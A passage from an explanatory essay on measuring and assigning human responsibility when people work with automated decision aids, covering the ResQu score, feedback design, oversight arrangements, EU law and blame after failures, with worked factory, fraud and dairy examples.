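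*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which corrective feedback can fail. The user's stated belief may not change, it may change too little, or it may change while the user's reliance stays the same. To find out which has happened, a factory can ask inspectors how many red lights in 100 are right, then compare their answers with the true figure and with how often they overrule the light. An inspector who answers "50" needs clearer figures. One who answers "82" but still overrules the light constantly may overrate their own judgment or may not know how to turn the figure into a decision.

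The user's own record helps in the last two cases. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability relied on AI too little, and another in which people with more realistic self-confidence used AI more sensibly. For the average weak participant, the record should separate the two colours:

| | Overrides | Right | Needed to break even |
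|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, item accepted | 46 | 23 (50%) | 60% |
| Green light, item rejected | 50 | 15 (30%) | 40% |

The inspector can see from this record that they should overrule both colours less often. The record also avoids comparing the person's 69 per cent accuracy with the machine's 87.5 per cent, which would be discouraging and wouldn't show the inspector what to do next. A percentage based on a few dozen overrides is only rough, and an inspector who has made five should not see one.

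### Showing users their own share

Douer and Meyer propose giving users continuous feedback on the system's performance, their own performance and their unique contribution. They suggest measuring the first two with precision and recall, and the third with the ResQu score. They propose this because participants based their sense of responsibility mainly on how good the aid seemed. Feedback on actual contribution might correct that impression, both for users and for observers such as managers.

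Neither of their experiments tested this, and nobody appears to have published a test since.

Precision (the positive predictive value) and recall (the hit rate) are an incomplete starting point because neither measures how reliable an all-clear is. When 2 per cent of items are defective, the lamp's precision is 12.5 per cent and its recall is 87.5 per cent, but the inspector can't tell from these figures alone that a green light is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

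The ResQu score is harder to use as feedback. Most people would take 46 per cent as a better result than 12, although in this case it earns fewer points. Random overrides would raise the score. A better classifier would lower it even if the inspector worked as before, and the inspector could feel demoted. Showing the optimal score beside the measured one would remove some of the ambiguity, but that requires good estimates of both sensitivities. Douer and Meyer list the effect of errors in these inputs as a subject for future research.

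A more basic problem is that accurate feedback may demoralise users. A weak inspector who is told "your share is 12 per cent" could lose motivation or interfere needlessly, as Douer and Meyer expect of users who sense how little they add. Managers who see the scores could make this worse by demanding more overrides from the lowest scorers.

For these reasons, the score is better suited to designers and auditors until someone has tested its effect on users. Users can be shown the override record and told honestly what their job is for. If the inspector is mainly useful for checking samples and noticing when the lamp drifts, the display should report the results of that work.

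A proper test would randomly assign users to see predictive values alone, predictive values with their override record, or both of these plus the ResQu score, and then compare the groups' points, measured shares of responsibility and responsibility ratings. If individual shares varied as much as they did in the rectangle experiments, the test would need about 63 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in share between two groups.

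The ratings matter because felt responsibility may not change in step with reliance. A display that improved inspectors' opinion of the lamp might lower their sense of contribution before it changed any of their decisions. The experiments described so far measured reliance, accuracy, checking or confidence, which can't stand in for felt responsibility. Researchers can collect responsibility ratings alongside such measures. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, recorded decision accuracy and speed, and asked participants how morally responsible the overseer, the system and its developer were. It varied the number of actions the overseer could choose from, which affected both the ratings and accuracy, but it did not vary what the overseer knew about the system.

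### Updates and changed conditions

An update can invalidate what users have learned about an aid. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version can make the team worse if it errs in places where users had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the lamp makes 125 errors in 1,000 items, 60 of them on the 150 shiny items. The inspector knows this, so she judges the shiny items without the lamp and gets 80 per cent of them right. An update then cuts the lamp's errors to 81, only 10 of them on shiny items.

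| | Errors on shiny items | Errors on other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lamp, inspector judges shiny items | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| New lamp, inspector not told | 30 | 71 | 101 |
| New lamp, inspector told to follow it | 10 | 71 | 81 |

Users who aren't told that the lamp has improved make more errors with it. Bansal and colleagues suggest training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. This can reduce accuracy, so a designer has to weigh the lost accuracy against the effort of retraining users.

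*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how a doctor might enter the same information before and after an update and get two different diagnoses, with no explanation. It reports that performance can drop steeply after an update and recovers only as users learn how the new version behaves. Users may not realise they have anything to learn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a study in which a simple notice that the model had changed helped repair trust after failures.

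Inspectors therefore need more than a notice that the software has "improved". Before their next shift, they should learn what changed and when, the new figures for red and green lights, whether the threshold moved, and which weak spots have appeared or disappeared. A few items on which the old and new versions disagree would make this concrete. The override record should also start again, because the old one covers the previous version.

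Sometimes the aid stays the same and the world changes. If defects fell from 40 to 2 per cent, a display that still gave red lights an 82 per cent chance of being right would be worse than no display. The lamp's own output can give a warning. Its red lights make up 0.125 + 0.75p of all items, so

p = (fraction of red lights − 0.125) / 0.75

If red lights fell from 42.5 to 14 per cent, the estimated defect rate would fall from 40 to 2 per cent. With 1,000 items, that estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it is precise enough to show that the rate has changed but not to set the new figures. The formula also assumes that the classifier is as accurate as before, so the factory should confirm the result by inspecting a sample.

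Users may adapt slowly to a decline in an aid's quality, even with repeated exposure. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers deliberately lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a series of decisions. The proportion of good final choices fell from 0.70 to 0.21 over the next five trials and recovered only to 0.33 in the five after that. Participants' first choices, made before they saw the advice, stayed about as good, so they could still decide for themselves but were giving up good choices to follow the advice. An organisation that detects such a fault should therefore switch the aid off at once and explain why, instead of waiting for users to notice.

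### When feedback is late or several aids are involved

Late feedback makes it hard to tell which decision caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh studied this in their naval game, in which 26 players each commanded five aircraft in one-minute steps. One AI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players could follow the damage as they played, but they saw a final score only at the end of each game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

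Players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence AI recommended sending them early and all together. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game many players delayed their attacks and kept their defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and often the wrong adviser. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so held aircraft back.

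The conclusion is plausible but not firm. Players who had followed the defence AI's timing changed their overall strategy fairly often after bad games, so some may have identified the real problem. The difficulty of the games also varied in a fixed order, and a player may have changed tactics to suit the next game rather than to correct the last one. The best strategy was only the highest-scoring one among those the players tried. Parakh and Feigh collected players' own explanations but did not analyse them for this paper.

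Factory inspectors can be misled in a similar way. Suppose they learn about their errors only when customers return defective items. The average weak participant with the strong lamp would accept 58 defective items in 1,000, and 35 of these would have had a green light. They would also reject 87 intact items, which no customer would see. Green is right 91 per cent of the time and the inspector already rejects too many green-lit items, but the returns would lead them to conclude that green lights are unreliable and that they should reject more.

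Feedback should therefore include the original item, the lamp's colour, the inspector's action and the number of similar decisions that turned out well. Checking a random sample of rejects would reveal errors that the feedback otherwise misses. When several aids contribute, the log should record each one's advice at each step, because a final score doesn't show which aid was wrong. Replaying a case with one piece of advice changed can help separate the aids' effects, but only if the organisation can simulate what would have happened next. In Parakh and Feigh's game, as in most real operations, one different decision changed the situation and all the advice that followed.

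## Setting the user's authority and accountability

A user's contribution depends on the aid's accuracy and on the duties, powers and options their organisation gives them. An inspector can know exactly how accurate the indicator lamp is but be unable to act on that knowledge, because the plant forbids overruling a green light or allows only four seconds for each item.

### Duties without power

In a responsibility-authority double bind, people must answer for an outcome but lack the power to change the process behind it. Suppose the factory holds its inspector accountable for every defective item that reaches a customer, but only a supervisor may reject an item with a green light. Of every 1,000 items, 400 are defective, and at a threshold of 1 the lamp gives 50 of those a green light. The inspector must answer for these 50 items without having the authority to reject them.

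Letting the inspector reject green-lit items too ends the double bind, but an ideal weak inspector would then catch only about four of the 50, because evidence strong enough to outweigh a green light is rare. Douer and Meyer treat this as a separate problem, in which users have full authority but chance and the aid's accuracy leave them little influence over the outcome. They also describe users who have authority but can't exercise it properly because the system is too opaque.

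Each problem needs a different remedy. A manager can end a double bind by changing a rule, and an engineer can make an opaque aid show its evidence. If users have authority and understand the aid but have too little information that the aid lacks, they need new information or less responsibility.

Paperwork can also take away authority that the job description grants. The ideal weak inspector's 16 or so overrides per 1,000 items add 7 points, so each is worth a little under half a point on average. If filling out a form for each override loses the factory more than that in working time, the average override isn't worth making. Inspectors who have to justify disagreeing with the aid, but not agreeing with it, will probably learn to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for both, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

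### Approving an action and stopping one

Users are in the loop if nothing happens until they approve it, and on the loop if the system acts by itself unless they stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the system still produces a decision without the user's contribution, as it does when the user is on the loop. A mandatory sign-off therefore puts the user in the loop, even if it has become routine.

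In the factory, an inspector in the loop would have to press a button before a red-lit item went down the reject chute. With an inspector on the loop, the item would go down the chute unless the inspector pressed a button within a few seconds. In both versions, the inspector could also reject a green-lit item.

Douer and Meyer's model gives both arrangements the same score because the user has the same information and the final say in each. They conclude that the difference between the arrangements is not always as large as people think. Their example of a weapon that classifies targets leaves out time, workload, stamina, stress and training.

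These omissions matter because busy or tired users may do nothing, which has different results in the two arrangements. Suppose an ideal weak inspector fails to respond to one item in five, at random.

| | Must approve each rejection | Can stop a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Red-lit item without a response | Goes to the customer | Goes down the chute |
| Points per 1,000 items | 526 | 706 |
| Measured ResQu score | 40% | 10% |

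In both columns, the theoretical share is 12 per cent and the inspector neglects the same number of items. But the inspector who must approve rejections earns 180 fewer points. This inspector also appears to contribute four times as much, because the log does not distinguish an unanswered red light from a decision to overrule it. The log should therefore record missing responses separately from deliberate choices.

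An organisation should choose the default it would want when nobody is paying attention. In this factory, accepting everything is a bad default, so a right to stop rejections is better than a duty to approve them. For a weapon, most people would want inaction to mean that it doesn't fire, even if operators then miss some targets.

A right to stop an action is also of little use if the user has too little time to decide. For example, an inspector might need eight seconds to judge an item but have only five to stop the chute.

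*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that only the corrective, on-the-loop role counts as oversight, and that approval given out of routine provides none. The warning about routine approval is fair, but a veto nobody has time to use provides no oversight either.

Organisations can use different arrangements for different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests having people approve individual decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable groups, and monitor the rest for exceptions. Approving everything is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Reviewing only overall performance takes less work but reveals harm to individuals late.

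Software developers who let AI agents write code seem to have reached a similar compromise. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, the repeating procedures these agents follow, and found a human approval step in 36 per cent of them, mostly before destructive or financial actions, or ones that affected live or outside systems. Because people trust plausible-looking plans too easily, it recommends asking for approval at the irreversible step instead of the routine ones.

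### Limiting the options

An organisation can also limit what users may choose. *Don't blame me* tested this with 274 online participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second flight videos, each showing a critical situation such as bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe. The number left to choose from was six, four, two or one, and stayed the same for each participant throughout the study.

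The AI left the correct action available in every flight except the last. The researchers made every action in that flight lead to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one failure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they, the system and its developer were.

Participants with one available action made better and faster decisions than the others, as expected, since they could go wrong only by rejecting the action or running out of time. They also felt less responsible, saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less knowledgeable. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in felt responsibility. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups either. According to the results section, the one-action and six-action groups differed in how responsible they held the system, but according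 to the abstract there was no change.

This suggests that cutting a list from six actions to two may neither improve safety much nor make users feel much less responsible. Cutting it to one can improve safety, but it makes the overseer's role a formality. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest differences between two, four and six actions. The AI in the experiment was also perfectly accurate, which made restriction look safer than it would be in practice. A real filter will sometimes remove the only safe action, so restricting users to one option improves safety only if the filter does this less often than users would choose wrongly.

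The responsibility ratings also need careful interpretation, because no participant could have prevented the last crash. Participants with several actions may have felt responsible because they wrongly believed that another button would have saved the drone. Participants with only one action could see that they had no alternative, so their lower ratings were more accurate.

A designer who only wanted overseers to feel responsible could exploit this by adding a useless second option. *Don't blame me* warns against such "pseudo-choices", and the option to reject every action was probably one. It could not rescue the drone, and participants used it in under 2 per cent of decisions. A useful restriction would let users see why the system removed an action and restore the action if the reason was wrong.

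### Telling users that they are responsible

Many organisations tell users that the decision is their responsibility, hoping this will make them check the aid more carefully. *Check the box!* tested whether this works with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by looking beyond the dashboard's opening page.

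Everyone received a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic description | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
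|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked because I felt responsible" (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than people who had read only the basic description. Those who read the warning visited nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job. For the second job, they spent about twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They also had a higher opinion of their own decisions, although no group chose significantly better applicants than another.

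Participants who visited more pages tended to choose better, so the checking was probably useful. But the average score in every group was already above four out of five, which left little room for a warning to raise it. The warning's effect on checking is also uncertain, since it was statistically significant on only four of the 18 measures.

*Check the box!* offers a possible explanation for why the responsibility message failed, citing research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided but not when they were responsible for the result. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the message also said that participants would have to explain their reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told both groups to verify the assessment, but only the warned group learned that it might contain errors.

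*Check the box!* cites flight-simulator studies in which people who were responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without thinking. Accountability can therefore help in some tasks, but it could do harm in others. In the rectangle experiments, weak participants already overruled a strong aid too often, and telling them that every decision was theirs would probably have made this worse.

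### Feeling in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. It usually falls as machines take over more of a task. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues showed this with a simulated aircraft in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). When another aircraft came into conflict with theirs, participants had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. At higher levels of automation, the system did more of these steps.

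After each button press, participants estimated how long feedback on the result took to appear. People normally perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, which psychologists call intentional binding. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reports that the estimated intervals grew longer as automation increased, so binding weakened. Berberian and colleagues also found that this measure was related to participants' explicit judgements of their own agency.

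Felt control and real contribution can move in opposite directions, although they fell together in that task. In a difficult game that Wen and colleagues describe, players moved a dot that responded with a delay. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command, although they had less control over the dot. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) cites a similar experiment in which the feeling persisted even after players learned that the computer's help explained their improvement. People apparently judge their control partly by how well things turn out.

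Users of a good aid can therefore feel in charge while contributing almost nothing. Pagliari and colleagues consider whether illusions of control could keep operators engaged, and say that designers would have to weigh this benefit against obvious ethical questions. The ethical case against such illusions is strongest when users are accountable for the result, because they may accept that responsibility while believing they have more control than they do.

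Designers shouldn't ignore users' sense of control, since people who lose it may stop paying attention. Pagliari and colleagues cite research in which drivers who had been using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency. They also cite a study in which messages about what a system was about to do increased its supervisors' sense of control and their acceptance of the system. Messages that arrive early enough can also give supervisors time to intervene. To find out whether supervisors actually have more control, an organisation has to look at what happens when they try to stop or change something.

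### What the law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to *Check the box!*, the human reviewer has to actively assess the system's output rather than passively approve it.

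Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do, including monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, interpreting outputs, and intervening or overriding. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

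These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Neither law sets a minimum share for the human. Suppose a bank employee reviews an aid's loan decisions, and the aid judges applicants so much better than the employee does that the employee's theoretical share is close to zero. The table compares this employee's abilities with those that Article 14 requires.

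| Ability | Could the employee have it? |
|---|---|
| Understand and interpret the output | Yes, with training and the aid's error rates |
| Notice anomalies | Only with information that doesn't come from the aid |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Yes, but even an ideal reviewer would follow most of the aid's errors |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Yes, but they will rarely have good grounds to do so |
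| Intervene or stop the system | Yes, if they have a working control and no penalty for using it |

Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, while the ResQu score measures their average effect, so a near-zero share is compatible with Article 14. An employee who reads the whole file, can reverse the decision and usually agrees because the aid is usually right could plausibly satisfy Article 22 as well. An employee who sees only the aid's recommendation has no basis for assessing it, however conscientious they are, so the decision would not really be theirs.

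In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score, even though the lender formally makes the decision. A measured share near zero could be evidence that a bank relies on the score this strongly. But an override quota would not help applicants, because it would give employees no better grounds for disagreeing with the aid.

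A bank could instead test its reviewers with invented applications that contain errors they could find in the file, and check whether their corrections take effect.

### Writing the role

To write a fair role, an organisation can:

1. List each duty as something the user does. "Responsible for quality" is too vague to test.
2. Ask whether the user has the information, time, skill and power that the duty needs.
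3. Supply whatever is missing if the duty is worth the cost.
4. Remove the duty if it isn't, and decide who will answer for the result instead.

Suppose the factory's weak inspector sees 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift, and a careful look takes 40 seconds.

| Duty | Information | Time | Skill | Power | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every item | Yes | No, it takes 11 hours | Yes | Yes | Remove |
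| Examine red-lit items and overrule the lamp if it is wrong | Yes | Yes, 4.7 hours | Barely | Yes | Remove |
| Let no defective item through | No | No | No | No | Remove |
| Notice when the lamp becomes less accurate | No, the inspector never learns an item's true condition | Yes, once other duties are gone | Yes | Yes | Support with a sample of items to dismantle |
| Stop the line if the lamp is failing | Yes, from the sample | Yes | Yes | No, only a supervisor can | Support with a stop button |

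The factory could keep the second duty, but even an ideal inspector would gain only three or four points per shift from it, and inspectors like the participants in the rectangle experiments would probably lose points. Without that duty, the inspector can spend the whole shift checking the lamp. If dismantling an item takes five minutes, the inspector can dismantle 96 per shift and finish a sample of 220 in less than three shifts.

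The inspector's role should also include a rule for when to act. A lamp with a d′ of 2.3 will be wrong on about 27 or 28 items in a random sample of 220. If its d′ has fallen to 1.8, it will be wrong on about 40. The factory could tell the inspector to stop the line and call an engineer if the lamp is wrong on 36 or more. This rule would detect this fall about four times in five, and would stop the line unnecessarily after about one sample in 20.

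The factory should accept those unnecessary stops in advance. If a manager reprimands the inspector after one, the inspector will hesitate next time, and the double bind will return despite the new button. Asking inspectors when one of them last stopped the line, and what happened to that person afterwards, can help show whether this is happening.

Under this role, the inspector answers for taking the sample as instructed, recording it honestly and stopping the line when the rule requires it. Someone else has to answer for the duties the factory removed. About 49 defective items in 1,000 would get through even if an ideal weak inspector checked every item, compared with about 50 with the lamp alone. Management chose an arrangement with that error rate, so it should answer for the errors, the threshold, the staffing and what happens when nobody responds.

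The developer should be accountable for the lamp being as accurate as promised under the conditions the developer specified. It should also be responsible for disclosing known weak spots, making the stop control work, and warning the factory before an update changes any of this. If the factory changes the threshold or uses the lamp on a different product, it has to measure the error rates again and be accountable for the new ones.

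## Judging the user's part after a bad outcome

In autumn 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported that one trader's unauthorised deals had lost it more than 2 billion dollars. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer use the case to ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and something goes wrong. Whether they should depends partly on how many such warnings were false and what else the recipients knew.

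The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, so it can't measure the user's responsibility for a single one. The average also hides large differences between cases. The weak inspector's 12 per cent covers many items on which they should follow the lamp and a few on which they should rely on their own observation. When a defective item reaches a customer, a reviewer needs to know which kind of item it was.

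### The user's share in one judgement

In 2023 Douer and Meyer proposed two measures for single events in which the user chose the action. (If a machine acted alone, as when a car brakes without the driver, they put the user's contribution at zero.) One measures the user's share in forming the judgement:

share = D(xₐ, xₐₛ) / [D(xₐ, xₐₛ) + D(xₐ, xₐₕ)]

Each x is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, such as "fraud" and "legitimate". xₐₛ uses only the aid's information, xₐₕ uses only what the user found out, and xₐ combines the two by Bayes' rule. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets that have nothing in common. With H for entropy and M for the average of two sets P and Q,

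D(P, Q) = √(H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)])

The share is 0 if the user's information left the aid's probabilities unchanged, and 1 if the aid's information left the user's unchanged.

Douer and Meyer's example can be recast as a fraud alert. Suppose 20 per cent of the transfers an employee reviews are fraudulent. The aid flags 69 per cent of the frauds and 7 per cent of the legitimate transfers. It flags a transfer, but the employee finds evidence in the account that is 29 times as likely for a legitimate transfer as for a fraud. The employee lets the transfer through, and it turns out to be a fraud.

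| Information used | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| The aid's alert | 72% |
| The employee's evidence | 1% |
| Both | 8% |

The distance between 8 and 72 per cent is √(0.970 − ½[0.403 + 0.858]), or 0.58. The distance between 8 and 1 per cent is 0.16. The employee's share is therefore 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79 per cent, even though the aid is more sensitive than the employee.

A court that divides damages by contribution should not assign the employee 79 per cent of the fault just because the employee supplied 79 per cent of the information. That information was good, but eight in 100 such transfers will still be frauds.

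The share also describes an ideal user, one who combined the evidence correctly. Douer and Meyer assume this because a reviewer usually sees the employee's action but not the reasoning behind it. The reviewer also has to reconstruct what the employee saw. A note made at the time is much better evidence of this than memory, because after a loss everyone may remember the transfer as more suspicious than it looked.

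### Whether the action was reasonable

Douer and Meyer's other measure compares the chosen action with the best one available:

reasonableness = exp[U(chosen) − U(best)]

U is an action's expected payoff, given everything the user knew. In the example, the payoff is 10 for a correct decision, −10 for blocking a legitimate transfer and −20 for missing a fraud. (The paper first lists the payoff for a missed fraud as 20, but its calculations use −20.) The expected payoff is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 for letting the transfer through and 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 for blocking it. Letting it through scores 1 because it has the higher expected payoff, while blocking it would have scored exp(−16), which is practically 0.

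That second result depends on the currency unit, because the formula uses raw payoffs without putting them on a common scale. Suppose the payoffs are in thousands of dollars. Restating them in tens of thousands shrinks the difference from 16 to 1.6, and blocking scores 0.20. In hundreds of thousands, blocking scores 0.85, though the decision and the money are the same. The best action always scores 1 and the ranking never changes, but the score can't be used to judge how unreasonable a worse action was until someone fixes the scale. Douer and Meyer remark that nearly all their results fall close to 0 or 1. With payoffs a tenth as large, many more would fall in between.

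A reviewer can avoid the problem by asking how strong the user's own evidence had to be to justify overruling the aid:

evidence needed = odds that the aid is right × (cost of wrongly overruling it / cost of wrongly following it)

After the fraud alert, the odds of fraud are about 2.55 to 1. Wrongly dismissing the alert costs 30 (minus 20 instead of plus 10), and wrongly blocking the transfer costs 20. Only the ratio of these costs matters, so the currency is irrelevant. To justify dismissing the alert, the employee needed evidence of about 3.8 to 1 (2.55 × 30/20) that the transfer was legitimate, and had evidence of 29 to 1.

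Two events can differ greatly even when they share the same average, as the example of the factory's weak inspector shows. Suppose the matched strong lamp showed green for two defective items and the inspector accepted both. One looked like an average intact item, and the other was two standard deviations longer than the midpoint.

| | Ordinary-looking item | Unusually long item |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a defect that the inspector needed | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
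| Evidence the inspector had | 0.6 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Probability of a defect, all information | 5% | 41% |
| Inspector's share in the judgement | 16% | 47% |
| Reasonableness of accepting, in points | 1 | 0.94 |

Accepting the long item was a tiny mistake, with an expected loss of less than 0.07 points. If the analyst had entered the payoffs in hundredths of a point, the reasonableness of accepting it would have been 0.001. The expected loss and the evidence ratio are therefore safer to report.

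### The dairy's false alarm

The Israeli dairy shows what can happen when coworkers judge such an event without these calculations. Douer and colleagues studied its control room, where an operator and a shift supervisor work 12-hour shifts. If the operator flushes a tank after a false empty-tank alarm, the detergent ruins the remaining milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts turning out green product. Checking the tank first takes the operator away from the control room for 15 minutes.

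The alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time, so, as calculated earlier, the operator should flush after every alarm and the ResQu score is 0.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated the operator's action from 1 to 5 and the operator's responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100 per cent.

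| | First incident | Second incident | Third incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | False | False | True |
| Tank last filled | Half an hour ago, by the supervisor | Some hours ago | Two hours ago, as the operator recalled |
| Operator's action | Flushed | Flushed | Checked first |
| Loss in shekels | 10,000 | 2,000 | 750 |
| Operator's own view | Mostly correct, low responsibility | The same | Correct |
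| Colleagues' view | All four held the operator fully or almost fully responsible | Three held the operator partly responsible, the production worker fully | Three still held the operator responsible for the delay |

In the first incident, colleagues said the operator should have called the supervisor, who was away on another task. But even a short phone call after every alarm would probably cost more than it saved. The plant gets about 144 genuine alarms a day and one false alarm a month, so when the operator has no special reason to doubt an alarm, flushing risks an average loss of only 1.26 shekels.

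In the third incident, the operator did what critics in the first incident might have wanted, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held him responsible for the loss. Most of the evaluators, though, thought he had acted correctly. An operator who expects blame whether he flushes or checks learns little from that blame about which to do.

Each role had only one respondent, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The operator may have been lenient because of his job, his personality or an interest in defending people like himself. The first two incidents differ in the size of the loss and the plausibility of the alarm, so either difference could explain the milder ratings of the second. Some respondents may have been rating the operator's duty to prevent losses rather than his causal contribution. The case shows that a wide gap between calculated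 and perceived responsibility can occur, but not how common such gaps are.

### Giving the operator a reason to check

The evidence formula also shows what the dairy could change. After an alarm, the odds that the tank is empty are 0.99975 to 0.00025, or 3,999 to 1. Wrongly overruling the alarm costs 750 shekels and wrongly following it costs 5,040 on average, so a check pays only if the operator's own evidence favours a full tank by

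3,999 × 750 / 5,040 ≈ 595 to 1

An operator who is right nine times in ten has evidence of 9 to 1. (The plant's unrounded figures give 579 to 1, which makes no practical difference.) About 300 to 1 would have been enough for the nearly full tank in the first incident, where the loss was 10,000 shekels.

A better memory is unlikely to give the operator that much evidence, because there are 30 tanks to keep track of. A record of when the tank was last filled, shown beside the alarm, might provide enough if tanks almost never run out soon after filling.

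The plant could test this idea with its own records. Suppose short circuits are equally likely at any time while a tank holds milk. A full tank lasts about four hours, so a quarter of false alarms would come within an hour of filling. At the average cost of a flush, those alarms would cost the dairy about 1,260 shekels a month, and the real loss would be higher because the tanks would still be nearly full. Checking the tank after every such alarm would cost 750 shekels each time it really was empty. The checks would therefore pay for themselves if tanks ran out within an hour of filling fewer than about 1.7 times a month, out of some 3,900 fillings.

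If the screen showed the filling time, the operator could have a real part in the decision. Their theoretical share would still be close to zero on average, because nearly every alarm would still require a flush, but they could prevent a loss on the few early alarms. A designer could also have the software hold the flush after an early alarm and prompt someone to check, which would not depend on the operator noticing the time.

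### People who act and people who watch

Douer and colleagues compare the dairy managers' ratings to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) ran a controlled comparison of actors and observers with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair did the rectangle task with a d′ of 1, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used the same weak and strong aids as in the first rectangle experiment. The two students then separately filled in identical questionnaires about the same decisions.

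| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical share | 69% | 12% |
| Measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's rating of the human contribution (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the human contribution (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers gave the actors no more responsibility overall than the actors gave themselves, but slightly less with the weak aid and more with the strong one. Observers' ratings were therefore 1.1 points lower with the strong aid than with the weak one, while actors' ratings were 2.0 points lower. At the end, participants rated which aid the actor had relied on more, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant more reliance on the strong aid. Actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

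Observers underestimated how much a good aid had changed the actor's part, even though they had watched every decision and its result. The direction of this bias matters for reviews, although the bias is weaker than the error Douer and colleagues suspected at the dairy. It is also weaker than the earlier experiments seemed to suggest, but those compared people's own contribution with a differently worded question about whether another person "remains responsible". Douer and Meyer suggest that a more distant manager might be more biased, which is plausible, but this experiment had no distant observers.

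The actors were also biased. With the weak aid, they rated their own ability at 4.3 and the aid's at about 3.7, although the two were equally sensitive. A reviewer should therefore check a user's claim that an aid was useless against the log.

### Blame for crashes and bad loans

Readers of an accident report know much less than those observers did, and they tend to blame the human. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, the study of crash blame from the first section, analysed answers from 238 of the 250 people it recruited. Each read one of five stories in which a car drove itself for a long time, suddenly prompted the driver to take over and crashed when the driver did not. The driver had been watching the road or had been distracted for seconds or minutes. Some distracted drivers had chosen to use the entertainment system, while others had let their minds wander.

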